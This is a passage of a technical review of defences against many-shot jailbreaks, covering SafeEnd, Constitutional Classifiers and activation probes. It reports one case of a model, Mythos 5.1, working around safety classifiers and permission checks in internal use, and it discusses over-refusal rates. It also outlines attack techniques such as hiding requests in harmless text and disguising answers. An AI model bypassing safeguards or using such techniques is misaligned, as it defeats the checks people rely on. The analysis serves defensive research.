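The researchers designed SafeEnd around a theory that harmful examples in a prompt act like a brief round of harmful fine-tuning. They started from the drift in activations mentioned earlier. They plotted the activations at the last token of a prompt on two axes fitted to harmful and harmless questions without examples. After one harmful example, the activations for a harmful question still fell among those for harmful questions. They moved steadily toward the harmless side with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and were entirely on that side with 16. This happened in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

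The plot has no control with harmless examples of the same length, so some of the drift could come from the prompt's length or format. Crossing to the harmless side can't be enough to make a model comply, because Qwen refused most requests even at 32 shots.

To explain the drift, the researchers relied on a result from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a layer that multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a(x) be the attention layer's output for a request x alone, and a(C, x) its output when a context C precedes the request. Define

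ΔW = W·(a(C, x) − a(x))·a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

Then (W + ΔW)·a(x) = W·a(C, x), so adding ΔW to the weights gives the same result as adding the context. For example, using single numbers instead of matrices, if W is 2 and the context raises a from 1 to 1.5, the output is 3. A weight of 3 would give the same output without the context.

This equivalence is exact, but it holds for any context, including one with no examples, and even for an untrained network. It therefore doesn't show that the model learns from the examples as it would through fine-tuning. Dherin and colleagues also add the context one token at a time and write the resulting weight changes as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that fine-tuning uses to reduce a loss. They acknowledge that any series of changes can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. They prove a true match with training on the examples only for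 a simplified kind of attention with hand-picked weights. In transformers trained on linear regression, they found that the implied changes were closely aligned with those from real fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the equivalence to every position in the prompt and to later layers, but also tests it only on simple linear regression.

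SafeEnd's developers go a step further. Let Z(x; θ) be the activations for the request under weights θ, Lᵢ the loss on the i-th harmful answer, and η the size of a training step. They treat N harmful examples as one small fine-tuning step on those examples, and a first-order Taylor expansion then gives

change in Z ≈ −(η/N)·Σᵢ ∇Z(x; θ)·∇Lᵢ

The activations should therefore move in the direction in which harmful fine-tuning would push them.

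### Where the argument falls short of a proof

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* calls this expansion a proof, although its limitations section describes the theory as an approximation. The expansion shows how a small fine-tuning step would change the activations, but the paper assumes from the outset that a prompt works like such a step. The expansion is also accurate only for small changes, whereas a successful many-shot attack completely reverses the model's behaviour.

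The formula doesn't obviously predict the drift, either. It divides by N, so it gives the average effect of the examples. If the examples are alike, doubling their number doesn't change the result unless η also grows with the length of the prompt.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) also presents evidence against the general idea that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. In-context learning depends strongly on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order. The two also changed the outputs of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, in different ways. The paper concludes that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. SafeEnd's developers cite it in support of their theory, even though it argues against treating the two as the same.

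The theory has most trouble with SafeEnd itself. It holds that the refusal adds a safe shift to the harmful one:

total shift at x ≈ harmful shift + safe shift

In the experiment, moving the refusal from the start of the prompt to the end cut the success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%. If the effect were a sum, the refusal should have worked about equally well anywhere in the prompt, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

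The refusal also can't shift the activations of a request that comes before it, because later text doesn't affect earlier tokens, so the safe shift at the request's tokens is exactly zero. The formula could apply when the refusal comes first, but the refusal hardly helped in that position.

The researchers cite *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the source of SafeEnd's question and answer, to explain how one refusal could outweigh hundreds of harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples, then repaired them by fine-tuning on a single refusal chosen by an algorithm from 256 candidates. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 0% in a Llama 3 model and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. They found that the main directions of the safety update were nearly opposite to those of the harmful update, which may be why so little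 data was enough.

In the experiment, however, the model was trained on the refusal ten times, which changed its weights, whereas SafeEnd puts the refusal in the prompt once. An example that works well in training may not work well in a prompt, and no comparison with other refusals or with a plain warning is reported. The theory may have inspired a useful defence, but the results don't show that it explains why SafeEnd works.

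### Which question the model answers

A simpler explanation is that the refusal comes just before the model's response, and recent text strongly influences what the model generates next. The refusal also changes what the model appears to be asked, because the attacker's request is now followed by another question that already has an answer.

The model could refuse the attacker's request, repeat the refusal it has just read, or say more about security checks. LlamaGuard-3 would probably score all three as safe, so the attack success rate doesn't show whether the model judged the request to be harmful or just lost track of it. The paper also doesn't say whether the added text sits inside the user's message or has its own role tags, which could affect how the model interprets it.

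With SafeEnd, Llama's score on harmless school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. The model would have failed nearly every problem if it had been answering the wrong question, so it can evidently find the real request when that request is ordinary and the prompt is short.

A prompt with many examples is a harder case. Suppose a user supplies fifty customer messages, each with the correct category, and then a new message to classify. SafeEnd would then add a question about security and a refusal. The model might still follow the fifty examples, or it might follow the most recent example, the refusal. The researchers tested long documents but not learning from harmless examples, so SafeEnd's effect on the model's ability to learn from examples, which the attack exploits, is unknown.

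A further test could put the refusal between the harmful examples and the request, so that it stays near the end but the request is still the last question. If the attack's success rate stayed low, the refusal's position near the end would be enough to explain the result. People could also read the replies to see how many of the refusals concern the attacker's request.

### Costs compared with two trained defences

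The researchers compared SafeEnd with two methods that fine-tune the model to resist multi-turn attacks. MTSA uses reinforcement learning over several rounds of simulated attacks. MUSE uses tree search to explore many possible conversations and find attacks, then trains the model to prefer safe replies over harmful ones. Training took 5.5 hours for MTSA and 4.2 hours for MUSE.

The table gives results for the two open models. GPQA contains very difficult science questions, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long documents.

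| Model and measure | Undefended | MTSA | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: many-shot attack success | 63.5% | 28.0% | 25.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: GPQA | 29.5 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: LongBench v2 | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest refusals | 9.0% | not reported | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B: many-shot attack success | 39.5% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 3.5% |
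| Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K | 89.8 | 85.5 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: GPQA | 42.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: LongBench v2 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: XSTest refusals | 19.3% | not reported | 25.6% | 19.7% |

MUSE and SafeEnd differ most clearly in over-refusal. MUSE tripled Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, while SafeEnd barely changed them. On OKTest, a similar benchmark, SafeEnd raised Qwen's refusal rate from 1.6% to 3.2%, and MUSE raised it to 11.6%.

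Llama's results on GPQA and LongBench v2 are little help in judging whether a defence harms the model's abilities. Both tests offer four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25, and Llama scores only slightly above that even without a defence. The GSM8K results and Qwen's GPQA results are more informative, and the trained defences lowered those scores by between 2 and 6 points.

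SafeEnd lowered all 28 scores reported for the four models, each by 0.7 points or less. With changes this small, chance would probably produce a few increases too, so an independent replication would be valuable. The figures for MTSA and MUSE also need independent replication because they come from the developers of a competing method.

SafeEnd requires very little extra computation. On a 64-shot prompt, it added about 0.05 seconds to Llama's response time, compared with 0.3 seconds for in-context defence with ten refusals.

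### Attacks designed around the added text

The SafeEnd study does not test an adaptive attack in its main experiments or its appendix, and it lists stronger adversaries as future work. This is a serious gap because SafeEnd adds the same short, published text to every prompt. An attacker can design a prompt with that text in mind and test that prompt in advance.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, adding refusals to the prompt helped much less when the attack was optimised against them. Two refusals at the start of the prompt cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 60% to 4% when the attack used suffixes optimised on other models. When the researchers optimised the suffixes on Vicuna itself with the refusals in place, the attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 95% without the refusals. SafeEnd's refusal is in a better position and might resist such attacks better, but its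 low attack success rates all come from attacks that weren't designed to overcome it.

Even rewording the attack's questions might weaken SafeEnd. According to the appendix, every harmful question in the researchers' examples began with "How can I", as does SafeEnd's safety question. The added refusal therefore looks like another of the attacker's examples, which may help it break the pattern. The researchers did not test attacks whose questions took a different form.

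## Constitutional Classifiers and the safeguards deployed in 2026

SafeEnd and the other defences described above all rely on the model to give a safe answer. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and have a separate system read the exchange and stop it if it becomes dangerous. This avoids the damage that retraining can do to useful abilities, but harmful examples are still just as likely to make the model write a harmful answer, so the outcome depends on whether the separate system catches it.

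Anil and colleagues had reported more success with screening prompts than with fine-tuning, and Anthropic has since published two generations of a screening system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The researchers chose classifiers partly because, in early experiments, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

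Constitutional Classifiers were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most of the harmful questions in a domain. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose an attacker using an unprotected model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the safeguards, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time, and a partial answer is enough to complete the step in half of cases. The average chance of completing a step then falls to 77%. This makes overall success about eight times less likely over ten steps and about 36,000 times less likely over 50. The calculation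 assumes that the attacker can't recover from a failed step, so it is more useful for explaining the choice of target than for estimating the benefit.

### Training classifiers from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons restricts categories such as obtaining controlled chemicals and scaling up their production, and permits others such as common medicines and school chemistry.

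A model without safety training generates requests and answers for each category. The researchers then create more examples by paraphrasing and translating these and adding known jailbreaks. For the first prototype, they also used a model to generate new attacks, some long or spread over several turns. If the rules change, they can generate new data and retrain the classifiers without collecting examples by hand.

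Without the data generated from the permitted categories, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. A developer sets the blocking threshold according to how many harmless requests it is willing to block, so a classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with dangerous chemistry needs a more lenient one.

The first system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier judges the prompt. The output classifier sees only the answer, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, only 117 had already revealed harmful information when the output classifier stopped them.

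Sharma and colleagues also tried in-context learning for the defence. They gave an ordinary Claude model labelled examples of harmful and harmless exchanges and asked it to classify new ones. It improved with more examples, but with 32 it still did worse than a smaller model they had fine-tuned.

### From an unusable prototype to a practical system

The team invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, none succeeded on more than five.

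The participants tried many kinds of attack, including few-shot ones, but Sharma and colleagues note that none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. The most successful participants mostly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or produced very long answers that scored points because of their length.

The prototype showed that classifiers could hold off skilled attackers, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It therefore did not show that classifiers could do this in a usable product.

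An improved version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. It cut the success rate of types of attack left out of its training from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The success rates come from automated tests, and nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to break this version.

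The average also understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry, especially advanced chemistry. In everyday conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so the problem may shrink as the underlying models improve.

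### Attackers turn to disguise

A system with separate input and output classifiers is vulnerable because neither classifier sees the whole exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two ways attackers exploited this. Some scattered a harmful request through harmless text so the input classifier didn't recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

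These attacks try to hide what the model is saying, rather than use many examples to change what it is willing to say. So the classifiers did not end jailbreaking in this domain, but they pushed attackers towards methods that make the model less useful to them. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on the GPQA Diamond questions. When Cunningham and colleagues put the questions through two such attacks, it scored 32.3% and 49%.

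Since guessing would score about 25%, the first disguise destroyed most of the model's advantage over guessing, while the second left about half of it. An attacker who wants correct technical instructions would lose a lot of accuracy with either one. But the loss varies with the disguise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Judging the whole exchange

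The 2026 redesign therefore starts with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then uses it as context to keep judging the answer as the model writes it. The existing input classifier also worked well in this role, so the researchers didn't need a new training method. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and the new arrangement took 50% more compute to run.

To save computation, the developer added a classifier about a third of the size in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, roughly 10% of the total, to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive without refusing many harmless requests.

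The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Much of the saving came from updating the larger classifier and the software around it, rather than from using two stages. Those updates had already cut the classifier's compute by a factor of three.

### A probe on the model's own activations

The final version replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model.

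The probe's score at token t is

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful.

The researchers made two changes to the usual way of training a probe. The first is smoothing, which averages the score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word can't get a whole exchange flagged. In deployment, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

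The second change deals with a problem in the labels. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for that opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. To avoid this, the researchers weight the error at each token by

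w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

Suppose an exchange has three smoothed scores, −2, −2 and 3, and τ = 1. The third position then gets about 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the high score is correct, and the low scores for the innocent opening add almost nothing to the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm and receives nearly the whole penalty. This matches how the probe is used in practice, since one high score is enough to trigger action.

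The team tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attacks had never been used in training. When the probe used both changes and all the layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It beat the smaller of the two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores matched less closely than those of the two separate classifiers, so each caught some attacks that the other missed. The researchers chose the best mixture using the test data, which slightly overstates the result, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

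In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

### What one finding can and can't show

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty programme on each stage of the redesign and on their rebuilt version of the first system. They classed an attack as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The 95% intervals in this table are calculated from the counts alone, assuming the attempts are independent.

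| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Findings / attempts | Findings per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
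| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs much less computation than the rebuilt first system. If the rebuilt system added roughly 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the original did, the final one would add less than 1%.

The evidence about robustness is much weaker. The paper describes the final system as the most robust of the four, based on one finding in 198,000 attempts. The exchange classifier had 2 findings in 226,000. If the final system were exactly as easy to break, the expected number of findings in 198,000 attempts would be 1.75, with a 48% chance of seeing one or none. The counts therefore don't show which of the two is more robust. If the true rates were 0.0089 and 0.0051 findings per thousand attempts, it would take about 7 million attempts on each system to show the difference reliably, more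 than 30 times as many as either received.

Even the comparison between the first and final systems is uncertain. The first had 13 findings and the final one had 1, but if they were equally robust, the final system would still have had at most one of those 14 findings about 15% of the time. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger. The three later systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, compared with the first system's 13 in 695,000, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 4% to 5% of the time.

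The tests also differed in which Claude model the system protected. For the last two tests, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones for practice, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. Some of these changes should have helped attackers, but the lower pay for partial successes could have reduced the number they reported.

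The time it takes to find a jailbreak is another possible measure of robustness. Participants found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the first system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. On the final system, the single high-risk finding took 30 hours and did not cover all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest minimum time for any of the systems, but the minimum of one value will usually be higher than the minimum of thirteen, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

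Participants in the bounty programme didn't find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak for the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks is therefore good evidence that one is hard to find, but it does little to show that none exists.

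Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the first system refused only 0.073% of requests. On that fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. All these rates are very low. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful.

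### Classifiers and very long prompts

A classifier changes the many-shot problem in a way that the power law doesn't capture. The NLL of a harmful answer still falls as the examples accumulate, exactly as it would without the classifier. The attack now has to succeed twice, though:

chance of success = chance that the model writes the answer × chance that the classifiers miss it

More examples can push the first factor towards 1, but if the classifiers miss 1% of such exchanges at every length, each attempt still has at most a 1% chance of success. This would have the same effect as a high floor K, except that the attacker can keep trying new prompts.

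That argument depends on the second factor staying small in long prompts. It may, because a many-shot prompt about weapons is full of the text that the classifiers are trained to detect. The advantage disappears if the examples concern other kinds of harm, because the classifiers could then detect the attack only from the final request and the answer. Anil and colleagues found that varied examples from other categories could work about as well as matching ones.

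Input length itself may also weaken safety classifiers. In *LongGuard*, they caught fewer harmful inputs as the inputs grew, even when the entire input was harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues' activation classifier also did worse after longer, gradually escalating conversations, though a probe trained on multi-turn conversations might do better.

The comparison between the probe and the separate classifiers doesn't settle this, because Cunningham and colleagues cut every prompt in it to 20,000 tokens. At 125 tokens per example, that is room for about 160 examples. The longest prompts in Anthropic's 2024 experiments were nearly 70,000 tokens. The limit is close to the average prompt length of about 19,300 tokens that Sharma and colleagues found in a sample of Claude.ai traffic. It didn't apply to the bounty programme, but Cunningham and colleagues give no results by prompt length. A useful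 test would place the same harmful request after 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and measure how often the probe and the classifiers each catch it.

### Safeguards on deployed models

Anthropic has since extended this design from weapons to hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes two products with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly. A company could not sell one set of weights in two forms like this if the restrictions were part of the weights. (Fable 5.1 already has a successor. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, included Fable 5.2 in results it announced on 1 December.)

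On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity, rather than looking for signs of harm as the earlier probe did. A separate classifier then helps decide whether to block the escalated traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology, with a fast topic filter followed by a more compute-intensive check. Anthropic trained the hacking classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by other models, with an emphasis on long agentic tasks because those would allow the most serious abuse.

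When the safeguards flag a request on most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, and the company concludes that Fable 5.1 is nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A legitimate user whose request is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

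False alarms are a bigger problem in cybersecurity than they were with weapons, because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, reasoning that attackers more often lack the source. It accepts that this blocks some people with innocent reasons. It also chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable. It expects the safeguards to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, but less often than those on Fable 5 did at launch.

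Whether users can see the safeguards also affects the number of false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's apology for making some safeguards invisible to users. Anthropic had hidden them because invisible safeguards could be narrower and so block fewer harmless requests. It explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

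Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards on Fable 5.1 as "extremely difficult, though not impossible" and reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but it is assessing its own product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives an outside comparison of four models tested under the same conditions in July. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. Leading commercial models can therefore have strong safeguards, but an attacker can choose a model that lacks them.

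The money or hours needed to find a jailbreak measure only part of its danger. Someone who spends months on a universal jailbreak could publish it, and then anyone could use it without repeating that work until the developer fixed the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system separately scores how easy a jailbreak is to find, how easy it is to use, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how much ability it gives the attacker beyond what other tools already offer. The last score limits the overall rating, so a jailbreak that ruined the model's answers would rate low even if it always got past the classifiers. The draft is open for comment until 21 December,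 and the group advises against relying on it before then.

The model's own behaviour still matters even with these safeguards in place. In Anthropic's tests with single harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In rare cases during internal use, the model also worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Classifiers are less reliable if the model they monitor sometimes works around them.

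### Few-shot learning on permitted and restricted topics

Unlike any of the trained defences, a classifier is guaranteed to have no effect on the answer when it lets an exchange through. The model has the same weights and prompt, so it learns from a user's examples exactly as well as before. Its scores on flipped labels, invented categories or sample dialogues can't change, whatever the number of shots.

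The system interferes with learning from examples only in the exchanges it blocks, but there the loss can be total. Suppose a toxicologist gives the model fifty labelled descriptions of chemical accidents and asks it to classify another. If the classifier flags the exchange, she gets no answer, or an answer from a weaker model. The classifier also has many chances to flag this task by mistake, because the prompt is long, every example concerns dangerous chemicals, and a single high score is enough to stop the answer. The 26% false-alarm rate on advanced chemistry questions suggests that such mistakes could happen fairly often with a system like the one from 2025. A test of few-shot learning on harmless tasks in chemistry, biology and security would show how much specialists lose, which an average over all traffic can't.

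The protection is just as limited in scope. Sharma and colleagues deliberately trained the 2025 chemical weapons classifiers to treat phishing, hacking and fake identity documents as harmless, so that the classifiers would learn a precise boundary around chemical weapons. They also got better results by starting from a model without safety training, probably because safety training gives a model a broader definition of harm.

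A classifier for weapons content would not block many of the attacks in Anthropic's 2024 experiments, such as those that produced insults. It also leaves the model itself as easy to influence as before.

A developer could also write rules and train classifiers for these harms, as Anthropic did for hacking. But the low refusal rates depend partly on how rarely people discuss weapons of mass destruction. Insults and deception are common in fiction, history and content moderation, and whether they are harmful often depends on the purpose. A classifier for abusive language could easily block a moderator's labelled examples, a legitimate use that circuit breakers might also disrupt.
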